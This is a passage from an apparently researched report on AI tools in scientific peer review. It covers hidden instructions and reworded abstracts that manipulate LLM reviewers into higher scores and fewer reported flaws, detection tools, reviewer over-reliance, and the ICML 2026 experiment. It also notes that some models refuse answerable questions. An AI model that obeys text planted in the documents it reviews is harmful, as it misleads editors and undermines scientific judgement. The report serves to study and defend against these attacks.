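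The hidden text also made the models worse at finding the flaws. The share of reviews that identified every flaw planted in the methods fell from 56.3% to 25.6%, and the share that caught at least one flaw in the results fell from 74.4% to 62.2%. The hidden text concerned only the paper's overall merit and did not tell the models to ignore anything. So an instruction about the verdict can also affect what a model reports about the content, and a reviewer who avoids asking for a verdict may still be misled.

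Asking for a stricter review did not solve the problem. Two of the models still recommended acceptance every time. The third, GPT-4o mini, almost never did, but it asked for only minor revisions to every manuscript, and its scores still rose.

Choi and colleagues used one base manuscript and models that were already old when the study appeared, and Tomazini and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025. The best models of late 2026 are probably harder to steer, but *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) concluded from a controlled test in the spring that current models remain susceptible. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the research, describes attacks that work through a paper's figures as well as its text.

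### Rewording without hidden text

An author can also influence a model with visible text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used a language model to reword only the abstracts of 100 papers. The main results come from 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI, which Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini rated on a ten-point scale.

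For about 38% of the papers, rewording the abstract in at least one of three styles produced a statistically significant rise in the model's rating. In those cases, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. Rewording worked most often on papers that the model had clearly rejected, raising the ratings of more than 50% of them. Abstracts tuned to one model also raised ratings from other models, though less often.

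One of the three styles exaggerated the paper's claims, so the 38% does not measure the effect of neutral rewording alone. But a style that had to preserve the abstract's meaning also raised ratings. The evidence is weaker for journal articles. Among 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, ratings improved significantly for four with Gemini and for only one with GPT, which is about what chance would produce. Li and colleagues suggest that the abstract matters less in a longer paper.

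Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 complete ICLR 2026 papers without adding experiments. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the original and rewritten versions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of request, rewriting model and reviewing model. The rise was significant in nearly every combination and tended to be larger with the GPT reviewers than with Claude.

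This average covers every paper, including those whose scores fell, so it isn't comparable with the gains that Li and colleagues report for successes alone. It also reflects more than style, because one of the four rewriting requests asked for an outright attempt to manipulate the reviewing model, and some rewritten papers added interpretations that the experiments did not support. A reviewer would struggle to notice a shift of 0.45 points, since GPT-5.5's scores for the same paper vary by about that much between runs.

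### What this means for answers to questions

Both rewording studies measured ratings, which most closely resemble answers to broad evaluative questions. Li and colleagues also collected separate scores for soundness, which rose more than those for presentation. A reviewer who asks "Are the paper's main claims well supported?" is requesting much the same judgement as a soundness score, so a reworded abstract could well produce a more favourable answer. In one example that Li and colleagues published, the model's review of the reworded version also listed fewer weaknesses.

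Rewording may have less effect on a question about one specific weakness. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* notes that a model may still recognise the same weakness but give it less weight in its overall judgement. If that is typical, a reviewer who asks whether the walking trial's confidence interval includes zero should still get the right answer, even if the rewording makes the tool rate the trial as a whole too highly.

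None of these experiments tested whether a reworded abstract or a hidden instruction changes the answer to a lookup question, such as how many people took part. Rewording an abstract doesn't alter the numbers in a table, so that risk is probably low unless the tool takes its answer from the abstract. The risk from hidden text is harder to rule out, because the text reaches the model along with the evidence.

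### Can screening catch it?

Li and colleagues report that CVPR, a computer vision conference, treats hidden instructions in manuscripts as an ethics violation that can lead to rejection without review, and that ICLR takes a similar position. ICML also forbids them, but it has placed its own hidden marks in manuscripts to detect LLM use, so hidden text in a conference PDF doesn't always come from the authors.

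To enforce such a rule, a publisher has to find the hidden text. PhantomLint, a tool that Gharami and colleagues describe, reads the page as an image, much as a person would see it, and compares the result with the text stored in the file. It flags anything that appears only in the file, then checks whether it looks like an instruction. The method depends on how accurately the software reads the page, and it can take a lot of computation to run on large numbers of papers.

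No publisher seems to have released figures on how many hidden instructions its checks catch or miss. In the Taylor & Francis case, the instruction got through peer review, editing and production, and a reader raised the alarm publicly. To rely on screening, a publisher would have to check the first submission, every revision and the final version.

Toolmakers can also make their products harder to steer. They could give the model only page images, which should exclude most text that people can't see. However, in a test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 answered questions about papers noticeably worse from images than from text. Toolmakers could also have a second model check the answer without seeing the manuscript. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), inserted text had only a mild effect on one review system by one of two measures, possibly because a second model that never received the text made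 the final assessment. The system also had a separate section on limitations, which the inserted text did not target.

None of these checks can detect rewording, because it involves nothing hidden. Li and colleagues consider it hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, and Baumann and colleagues note that it need not break any conference's current rules, since authors may use AI to improve their writing.

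## Do reviewers check the answers, and what do they miss by not reading?

Even if the authors are honest and the tool never makes a mistake, a reviewer who only asks questions can miss a flaw serious enough to reject the paper, because the tool answers the questions it gets and the reviewer may not know which one to ask.

### Every answer correct, and the flaw still there

In another invented manuscript, a team has trained software to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. A reviewer asks four questions and gets four correct answers, each with a passage that supports it:

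- How many X-rays did the authors use? 6,000.
- How did they separate the training images from the test images? At random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
- How accurate was the software on the test images? 94%.
- Did they compare it with doctors? Yes, with three radiologists, who averaged 89%.

According to the paragraph about the hospital, the X-rays came from 1,500 patients, an average of four each. The authors split the images, not the patients, between the training and test sets, so the same people appear in both. If a patient has four X-rays and each was assigned independently, the chance that a given test image has at least one other X-ray of the same patient in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. The software may have learned to recognise patients instead of pneumonia, and it could do much worse on new patients.

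The reviewer even asked about the split and got a complete answer. A good model might have added a warning, but a reviewer can't rely on that. Someone reading the methods in order would see the number of patients shortly before the description of the split and might connect the two.

Reviewers who open the PDF may only skim it, and one who skips the paragraph about the hospital will miss the flaw too. In *TreeReader*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed six graduate researchers from fields including chemistry and artificial intelligence, and all six were frustrated at having to sift through long papers for the few parts that mattered. But readers who skim still come across sentences they weren't looking for, while a narrow answer mostly contains what they asked about. A careful reviewer with a chatbot may well do better than a careless one with a PDF, but that would be because of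 the reviewer's care.

A tool can also suggest questions, as Frontiers' ready-made prompts do. If the reviewer asked "What could make the reported accuracy misleading?", a strong model would have a fair chance of spotting the repeated patients. But several reviewers may get similar suggestions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The points in two AI reviews overlapped 21.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for two human reviews. If suggested questions overlap as much as the AI reviews' points did, three reviewers who rely on them could easily miss the same problem. However, the AI reviewers' correct points were more often significant and well supported than those of the top-rated human reviewer, so the suggestions are worth having alongside a reviewer's own questions.

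### Chat as a substitute for reading

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Laban and Hwang, 2025) reports two small laboratory studies that give some idea of how many critical questions people ask when nobody prompts them. The participants, mostly students at a US university, were examining an AI-written answer that cited several papers, not reviewing a manuscript.

In the later study, 15 doctoral, medical and master's students each did two ten-minute tasks. They had to examine the evidence for one claim, such as one about how ChatGPT affects the diversity of people's ideas, as if preparing to explain it to a colleague. They used ChatDOC, a document chatbot loaded with all the cited papers, for one task. For the other, they used the researchers' own interface, which splits a sentence into separate claims, lists passages for and against each one, and opens the paper at the relevant place.

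Participants using the chatbot asked an average of 2.4 questions. Some asked for summaries or clarifications, and only two asked for evidence against the claim. One participant liked getting "an overview without going through details". Another admitted to using the chatbot too much and said that scrolling through its answers "funneled me into agreement". A third never really understood the main point.

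After each task, participants rewrote the claim from memory, and an outside judge graded what they wrote from 1 to 5 without knowing which interface they had used. The average grade was 2.87 after the chatbot and 4.00 after the new interface. Participants also recognised 17% of a sample of evidence after using the chatbot and 51% after using the new interface. The recognition test favoured the new interface because the researchers had picked the evidence from its lists, but this bias doesn't affect the grades. Participants found the two tasks about equally demanding.

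The main difference seems to be that the new interface showed people contrary evidence even if they didn't ask for it. One participant explained that with the chatbot, "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective". Of the nine participants who wrote a revision with evidence on both sides, seven did so after using the new interface.

In the earlier study, the 20 participants opened about four papers per task with the new interface, but only about one when they had ChatDOC and a table of findings from Elicit. Five participants added false information to the text they were revising, all while using ChatDOC and the table. Kambhamettu and colleagues didn't include a group who only read the papers, so their results show that one AI interface beat another but don't measure how much understanding people lose by chatting instead of reading.

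Zhang and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They built a reader that shows an LLM's summary of each section and reveals the original text on request. Five computer science researchers used it for one paper and an ordinary PDF reader for another. After five minutes of skimming, they felt on average that they understood the paper and its strengths and weaknesses better with the summaries. But these gains are self-reported, and feeling well informed about a paper's weaknesses is risky if the summaries left some out.

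The researchers in the earlier interviews were more wary. Five of the six used LLM tools to summarise papers, but all six doubted the quality of the information for peer review, and four feared that LLMs would make reviews worse. Two thought LLMs might complement human reviewers by being more objective.

### Do people catch wrong answers?

Overreliance means accepting a tool's wrong answer when the user could have checked it. Researchers usually study it by planting errors in a chatbot's answers and seeing which ones people repeat.

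Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 77 participants from two universities in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. In one of three tasks, participants had 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word scientific article. The article and the chatbot were side by side on the screen, so participants could check everything. The chatbot's summary contained 11 small errors, such as replacing "particulates" with "cells" in an explanation of sneezing. If a participant challenged an error, the chatbot did not retract it.

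The researchers recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, grouped similar stretches of behaviour, and compared the groups with how many errors people kept. Reading the task page closely at the start never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. In another task, which involved planning a trip, frequent copying and pasting of long passages was associated with high overreliance, while people who edited what they pasted kept fewer errors. In a quiz, some participants hesitated, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway.

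These are correlations, and people who read first may be more careful in general. Liu and colleagues also set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot. But reviewers are short of time too, and the result is consistent with reading first helping people notice errors.

People don't always check a chatbot's answers, even when they can. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 online participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the particular answer. This is worrying for peer review because a reviewer who never checks will accept an implausible answer as readily as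 a plausible one.

Participants also agreed with more of the wrong answers when the chatbot's manner was warm than when it was neutral. Those who consulted a second AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. The questions were general knowledge, though, whereas a reviewer with a confidential manuscript can usually look up the answer only in the manuscript itself.

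Yazan and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) that compares using a chatbot with reading. People who used ChatGPT to check factual claims were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Average accuracy can therefore hide the harm from overreliance, because the many cases where the chatbot is right make up for the few where it misleads people. An editor who receives one review of one paper could get one of those few cases.

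### How reviewers responded at ICLR 2025

None of those experiments recruited people as peer reviewers. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had reviewed for the ICLR 2025 conference and interviewed nine. An AI system commented on reviews they had submitted, flagging vague criticisms, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and they did not use the system to ask questions about a manuscript.

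Of the 51 reviewers surveyed, 40 (78%) said they had intended to revise their reviews, and 29 (57%) did. The survey probably attracted unusually engaged reviewers, since a far smaller share revised anything in the conference's much larger randomised trial. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the feedback in that trial had no effect on acceptance rates. Most of the changes reviewers described to Chen, Zhong and colleagues were additions or clearer wording. One reviewer reported "some language changes, but not my decisions."

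Several of these reviewers found the feedback generic and ignored it, and more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They also noticed when the system had misread them. One had asked the authors for an extra experiment and explained why, and the system then suggested asking the authors why they hadn't run it. The reviewer could spot the mistake at once because it concerned the reviewer's own text. A reviewer who asks a chatbot about an unread manuscript lacks this advantage, so this study gives little reason to expect the same scepticism.

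The interviewees wanted future tools to provide summaries, help with finding related work, and background on unfamiliar fields, which is closer to querying. One said of computer vision papers, "I have no idea what those numbers really mean". The researchers who spoke to Zhang and colleagues likewise found LLM summaries most useful for papers outside their field. So people seem to want help most with unfamiliar fields, where they are least able to tell whether it is right.

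Checking also uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe earlier research in which reviewers who used ChatGPT found it easier to put their judgements into words but finished no sooner, because they had to verify what it wrote. This suggests that some reviewers do check, and those in a hurry have a reason not to. In May 2026, Baumann and colleagues still listed as an open question whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

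### Why a citation can raise trust without raising accuracy

Many tools attach evidence passages to their answers, which help a reviewer who reads them. A reviewer who sees the passages but doesn't read them can learn something about whether an answer is right only if the tool attaches fewer passages to wrong answers than to right ones.

Suppose that a tool gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. It attaches a citation to all 90 and to nine of the ten wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a citation is right is then:

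P(right | citation) = 90 ÷ (90 + 9) ≈ 91%

That is barely better than the 90% for answers in general, but the citation makes every answer look as if someone has checked it. Nearly all of the benefit comes from opening the cited passages. If the reviewer opens all 99 and finds that seven don't support the answer, 92 answers remain, of which 90 (98%) are right.

A quick look may not be enough either, because a passage on the right topic can seem to support a claim when it doesn't. Kambhamettu and colleagues audited the passages their software found. The earlier version, which used GPT-4o, labelled 33 passages as direct support for a claim. By a strict standard, only six were, while 19 were relevant but did not establish the claim. An outside judge agreed with only about three quarters of the "supporting" labels from the later version, which used GPT-5.1. The audits used different questions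 and standards, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

Links to the source may increase trust, but the evidence is slight. Zhang and colleagues tested LLM summaries in which every point linked to the original text. Five participants rated how far they agreed that each tool was "very reliable" and always correct, and on average the summaries scored higher than a PDF reader that only displays the paper. With so few participants, the difference could easily be chance, and the links may not have caused it.

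Reviewers also can't rely on refusals in place of checking. Even a recent model, Qwen3.8-Max, often declined questions that the paper answered and answered others that it should have declined. A refusal is therefore a good reason to search the manuscript, while getting an answer is only weak evidence that the manuscript supports it.

### Checking the review against the manuscript

Another approach is to check the finished review. *PEERISPECT* (Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for reviewers, authors and editors. It breaks a review into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions. For each claim, it searches the manuscript for the most relevant passages, and an LLM decides whether they support, partly support or contradict the claim, or leave it undetermined. The tool lists the claims with these labels and highlights the passages in the PDF.

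Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, built a similar system and a larger test, with 800 claims from reviews for the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024. They labelled 300 by hand. The two teams overlap, and most of their members work at Reviewerly, a company that offers Peerispect.

Both teams also tested claims taken from the papers themselves, which are true by construction. The results look excellent on those and poor on claims from real reviews:

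| Claims tested | Number | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peerispect, from papers | 500 | 90.5% | 100% |
| Peerispect, from reviews | 150 | 28.7% | Not reported |
| Peerify, from papers | 500 | 90.4% | 100% |
| Peerify, from reviews, labelled by hand | 300 | 38% at most | 36% |
| Peerify, from reviews, factual claims only | 131 | 52% | 43% |

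The high scores mean little, for the reason given in the last column. Every claim in those tests was true, so a program that labelled everything "supported" would have scored 100%, and the tests don't measure whether a tool would catch a false claim. On real review claims, Peerispect scored 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. Ghorbanpour and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of the task and see their results as practical reassurance for users. That seems too generous, because the tool is meant for this task, however hard it is.

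But the tests are somewhat unfair to the tools. For Peerispect, the correct label depended on how the authors had replied to the reviewer, while the tool was given only the manuscript. If the authors conceded a point that the paper doesn't mention, the tool had little chance of getting it right. The labels for most of Peerify's review claims also come from author replies. The 131 factual claims are a better test of what a tool can check against the text, but the best system that used retrieval was still wrong nearly half the time. The tests also used small or inexpensive models, such as o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

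Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues examined 150 of the errors that models made on true claims from papers. In 83 of them, the system found the right passage but didn't mark the claim as supported, because the passage didn't repeat some small detail such as an exact count. In another 54, the search missed the passage. A reviewer whose correct statement gets a warning should therefore look at the highlighted text before deleting anything. The researchers intend the system to flag doubtful claims and show the passages, leaving the decision to a person.

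Even a perfect version could check only the claims in the review. The reviewer of the X-ray paper might write that the authors split 6,000 images at random and reached 94% accuracy. The checker would label both claims "supported" but miss the repeated patients, because the review doesn't mention them.

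## Do wrong answers reach editorial decisions?

If a review overlooks the repeated patients in the X-ray paper, the other reviewers, the authors or the editor could still correct the mistake before it affects the decision. No published study seems to have traced an AI tool's wrong answer to a reviewer through to an acceptance or rejection, so the evidence has to come from studies of the separate steps and from one large experiment at ICML 2026.

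### Two errors from one failed search

Suppose a tool fails to find the protocol in the walking trial's supplement. The reviewer asks whether the authors provide a protocol, and the tool answers that they don't. The reviewer then asks whether the investigators changed the primary outcome, and the tool answers that there is no sign that they did. Both answers are wrong for the same reason, but they affect the review very differently.

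The answer about the protocol leads the reviewer to write a false criticism, "The authors do not provide a protocol". The authors have a strong incentive to disprove this, and can do so by citing a page number. The answer about the outcome instead causes the reviewer to miss a flaw. Since the review doesn't mention the change, nobody has anything to dispute.

| Who could stop the error | False criticism (no protocol) | Missed flaw (changed outcome) |
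|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Searches the supplement before criticising | Reads the protocol's list of changes |
| Another reviewer | Points out that the protocol is there | Finds the change independently |
| The authors | Give the page number in their reply | Have no reason to mention it |
| The editor | Opens the page that the authors cite | Has to look through the supplement unprompted |

### How a false criticism can survive

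Reviewers made false criticisms before they had chatbots. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. Nearly all the reviews were written before ChatGPT appeared. The students found that 15.2% of the weaknesses were incorrect or rested on an incorrect premise, and that the paper already answered 26.4% of the questions. A good tool could reduce both figures, particularly the second, if reviewers asked it their questions before sending them to the authors. But a tool that often declines answerable questions, as Qwen3.8-Max did on *PeerQA*, would increase both.

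Most reviewers who use LLMs believe they catch the errors. In the ICML 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues, 83.7% of LLM users reported reading and verifying the output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind at least every substantive claim in their reviews. These figures are self-reported, and a reviewer who had accepted a wrong answer would also stand behind it.

The next chance to stop a false criticism is the authors' reply. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared more than 73,000 review scores before and after rebuttal. In 2025, 75% stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell; in 2024, 81% stayed the same. Replies that backed up a clarification with evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague defences, which is encouraging for authors who can cite a page that answers the criticism. However,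 reviewers joined the discussion for only about half of the reviews in 2025.

Scores changed little at other conferences too. At the 2020 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, only 8% of 2,273 replies changed a paper's average score by half a point or more, according to figures in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023). An unchanged score doesn't prove that a reviewer kept a false criticism, because most criticisms aren't false and a reviewer can withdraw a small one without changing the score. Small score changes can also affect which papers are accepted. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of papers, and Kargaran and colleagues estimate that nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the replies had dropped out of it afterwards.

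The other reviewers may reduce the effect of a false criticism or add to it. Kargaran and colleagues found that a reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores were the strongest predictors of a change in score, and that disagreement fell by 9–10% after the replies. This pull towards agreement should help the authors when only one reviewer has made a false criticism, but if two have made the same one, the third could come to agree with them.

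A reviewer may also use the tool to judge the authors' reply. Of the ICML reviewers under Policy B, which allowed some LLM use, 15.3% had used an LLM to understand, evaluate or respond to authors' replies. If the tool still can't find the walking trial's protocol, its answer may contradict what the authors say about their own supplement.

Some criticisms are also harder for other people to check. Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, examined 2,000 papers from four conferences and found that the latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models tended to criticise fine technical details that were not central to the paper. They had been asked to write reviews, so a reviewer who asks about the main results may see less of this. But at a conference like ICML, where reviewers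 don't have to read the appendix, a false criticism of something in it may reach an editor and other reviewers who have never read the appendix.

In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a researcher describes receiving a review that listed more than 20 numbered weaknesses, including several factually wrong claims, and gave the paper the lowest possible score with the highest possible confidence. After the authors replied, the reviewer said their clarifications reinforced the concerns, and the conference rejected the paper. The researcher suspects that an LLM helped write the review but has no proof, and the account gives only the researcher's side. When reviewing other papers with an LLM's help, the same researcher caught several unfair comparisons by tracing numbers through appendices and cited papers.

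### What the editor can do

An editor can check a criticism against the authors' reply and the page it cites, but the main obstacle is time. ICML 2026 had 1,728 area chairs for 24,661 submissions, about 14 each. They also had little information about how each review was produced. One wrote in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that area chairs did not know which LLM policy each paper followed.

There is only weak evidence that editors could use an LLM to flag false criticisms. Ryu and colleagues tested eight models on the points that the graduate students had checked, and the models agreed only moderately with the students (a kappa of 0.3–0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements came from faulty reasoning by the models.

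In the ICML survey, 75 of 160 area chairs had used LLMs for their own work. Of the 72 who described how, nearly half had used an LLM to combine the reviewers' opinions, 17% to understand papers and 13% to deal with authors' replies. If an area chair asks a tool to summarise three reviews, the summary will probably repeat a false criticism made in one of them. An area chair who asks the tool about the manuscript may get the same wrong answer as the reviewer and mistake it for independent confirmation.

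In *Refining the Review Cycle*, NeurIPS announced a pilot in which area chairs write an initial assessment before the authors reply. An area chair who has to decide early which criticisms matter might spot a false one, or at least show the authors which ones to answer first. The pilot does little about a flaw the reviewer missed unless the area chair finds it.

Reviewers often miss flaws without AI too. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. A reviewer who relies on a tool may therefore miss a flaw they would have missed anyway, and a tool that caught it would improve the review.

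### When reviewers share an error

Journals and conferences ask several people to review a paper partly so that they can correct each other. This works best when their errors are independent. Suppose that three reviewers each have a 10% chance of being wrong about whether the walking trial has a protocol, and the editor believes the majority. The majority is wrong if exactly two reviewers are wrong or all three are:

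P(majority wrong) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority is wrong is 2.8%. If all three rely on the same answer from the same tool, the chance is 10%, because they are all right or all wrong together. It is also 10% if only two of them share the answer, because two reviewers are a majority.

Sharing an AI tool's output does more damage when the error is a missed flaw, since a flaw normally gets through only if every reviewer misses it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of planted errors from a single prompt. If three reviewers each had a 40% chance of missing a flaw, and their misses were independent, all three would miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If they all relied on the same output, they would all miss it 40% of the time.

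Real reviewers will fall somewhere between these extremes, because they ask different questions and use different tools. Baumann and colleagues provide some evidence on how alike the tools are. They converted reviews of 60 ICLR papers into vectors and measured their cosine similarity. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for AI reviews. The gap grew when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't explain it.

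AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other more than human reviews did. The average similarity was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. Repeated wording accounts for part of this, since one Claude phrase appeared in reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The difference was much smaller among reviews actually submitted to ICLR 2026, where the average was 0.486 for those Pangram's detector classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest.

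Scores show a similar pattern. Those from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. This doesn't prove that the models share errors, since they may agree because they are right. The scores also came from complete reviews rather than answers to questions. Narrow questions with answers in the text should produce even more agreement, which is good when the answer is right. Still, the results suggest that three reviewers who ask different chatbots for a paper's weaknesses will get less varied advice than three people would give.

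Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper, using 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review. Given an accepted and a rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. The area chairs saw the scores when they decided, so this difference may only show that they gave human reviews more weight, not that the human reviews were better.

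### LLM-assisted reviews and acceptance

If reviewers who use LLMs miss more flaws, their scores for weak papers should be too high. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found this pattern in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They counted a review as LLM-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that an LLM had produced more than 15% of the text. They estimated each paper's quality from the score of one human review set aside for that purpose.

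When the held-back score was 3 or lower on ICLR's ten-point scale, LLM-assisted reviews rated the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews. For good papers, the gap disappeared. LLM-assisted reviews also matched the final decision slightly less often (73.8% compared with 77.7%). Among papers with a held-back score of 5, nearly all the mismatches were favourable reviews of papers that ICLR rejected.

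Missing flaws would make reviewers more lenient towards weak papers, but this leniency could have other causes. Reviewers who are short of time or outside their field may be both more lenient and more likely to use an LLM. The detection method also relies only on wording, so it counts reviewers who had a chatbot polish a careful review and misses those who queried the paper and then wrote the review unaided.

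Reviewers seem to correct some of the model's leniency. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7 regardless of quality. The LLM-assisted reviews that people submitted separated good papers from bad much better.

An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), paired ICLR 2024 papers that had similar topics, reviews and scores, but only one paper in each pair had received an AI-assisted review. That paper was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted on average, and 4.9 points more likely if its scores were borderline. Pairing can't remove every difference between the papers, and the models reviewers used are now old.

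Sharma and colleagues also examined metareviews, in which area chairs summarize the reviews and recommend a decision. By their measure, up to 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews had LLM assistance. Among papers with similar scores, an LLM-assisted metareview was associated with about 24% higher odds of acceptance, equivalent to the difference between a 50% chance and about a 55% chance.

When GPT-4o wrote metareviews alone, it accepted 19.1% of 230 papers, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%, so the area chairs were probably not just following the model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use LLMs mainly to write up acceptances, which are easier to summarise, or that lenient area chairs use them more. In either case, the LLM would not have changed the decision.

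### The ICML 2026 experiment

Only a randomised experiment can separate the effect of LLM use from differences between the people who use LLMs. Kim and colleagues ran one with the organisers of ICML 2026. Policy A banned LLM use in reviewing, and Policy B allowed it for understanding the paper and related work and for polishing the review.

Of the main-track papers, 7,041 (29.4%) had authors who insisted on Policy A, and the other 16,877 had authors who allowed either policy. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred Policy A, 33.9% preferred Policy B and 49.9% were happy with either. The researchers randomised in two ways, and only where people had left the choice open.

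Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy, they first switched a random 10% (1,686) to Policy A and left the other 15,191 under Policy B. All reviewers of a switched paper worked under Policy A, but a paper left under Policy B could have reviewers from both groups.

| Average result | Switched to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
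| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Policy B made reviews about 7% longer and slightly raised the area chairs' ratings of them. It had almost no effect on scores, confidence or decisions. The results were similar whether none, some or all of a paper's reviewers worked under Policy B.

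The researchers then randomised the reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed Policy B, putting 1,008 under Policy A and 912 under Policy B. On 940 papers, each group had at least one reviewer, so differences between papers could not affect the comparison. Reviews under Policy B were 199 characters (about 5.5%) longer. Scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), and reviewers' confidence was nearly identical. This time the area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

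### How ICML's reviewers used LLMs

The survey by Kim and colleagues covered 1,486 people who had worked on the conference, including 1,311 reviewers and 160 area chairs. Of the 662 reviewers who had used an LLM, 66.5% had used it to understand the paper, 73.8% to polish text, and 37.5% to review related work.

Many reviewers had broken their policy. Of the 732 who reported working under Policy A, 165 (22.5%) had used an LLM anyway. Of the 425 under Policy B, 155 (36.5%) had used one in a way the policy forbade, such as brainstorming feedback (24.2%) or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which Policy B did not explicitly address. So much of the querying under Policy B went beyond lookup questions.

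Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or were unsure where the limits were. One admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", which is the most direct sign in the survey that a tool's answer can affect a reviewer's recommendation. It is unclear from the comment whether the LLM was right.

About three quarters of users said the LLM saved them time, about as many thought it improved their reviews, and 57.2% felt more confident in their evaluations. But in the experiment, the two policies produced almost the same confidence ratings. Reviewers may have overestimated the benefit, or too few may have changed their behaviour for the ratings to differ.

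The respondents were probably more conscientious than the average reviewer. ICML gave its Gold award to 25% of reviewers, but 41% of the reviewers who responded had one. The researchers also excluded people the conference had caught breaking the policy. Adjusting for the awards barely changed the rates of rule-breaking, which became 23.3% and 35.9%.

### Why the null result does not show that querying is harmless

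The experiment compared two policies, not users with non-users. Because some reviewers used LLMs under Policy A and others didn't use them under Policy B, the comparison understates any effect that LLM use has on a review:

observed difference = (share using LLMs under B − share using them under A) × average effect per user

Kim and colleagues estimated these shares by running Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews. It flagged AI involvement in 47.8% of reviews of papers under Policy A and 63.0% under Policy B. If using an LLM raised a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, a substantial amount on a six-point scale, the observed difference between the policies would be only (0.630 − 0.478) × 0.3, or about 0.05 points.

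Those rates include papers whose authors had insisted on Policy A. The other estimates of use give different answers:

| Estimate of LLM use | Policy A | Policy B | What a 0.3-point effect would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, all papers | 47.8% | 63.0% | 0.05 |
| Detector, randomised papers only | 41.2% | 63.0% | 0.07 |
| Detector, randomised reviewers only | 51.8% | 64.6% | 0.04 |
| Reviewers' own reports | 22.5% | 91.5% | 0.21 |

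The comparison of randomised reviewers could easily have missed a difference of 0.04, since its confidence interval extends about 0.07 either way. The comparison of papers is more precise. Its published averages and spreads imply an interval from about −0.02 to 0.05, so it would probably have detected a difference of 0.07. But the detector's estimates come from a few hundred reviews, so the gap of 21.8 points between the randomised papers could be off by about nine points either way. The experiment is therefore some evidence against an average effect as large as 0.3, but it could not have detected an effect of 0.1.

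If the reviewers' self-reports are accurate, the experiment is much more informative, because even a modest effect should have been visible. But reviewers who broke Policy A had an obvious reason not to admit it, even in an anonymous survey.

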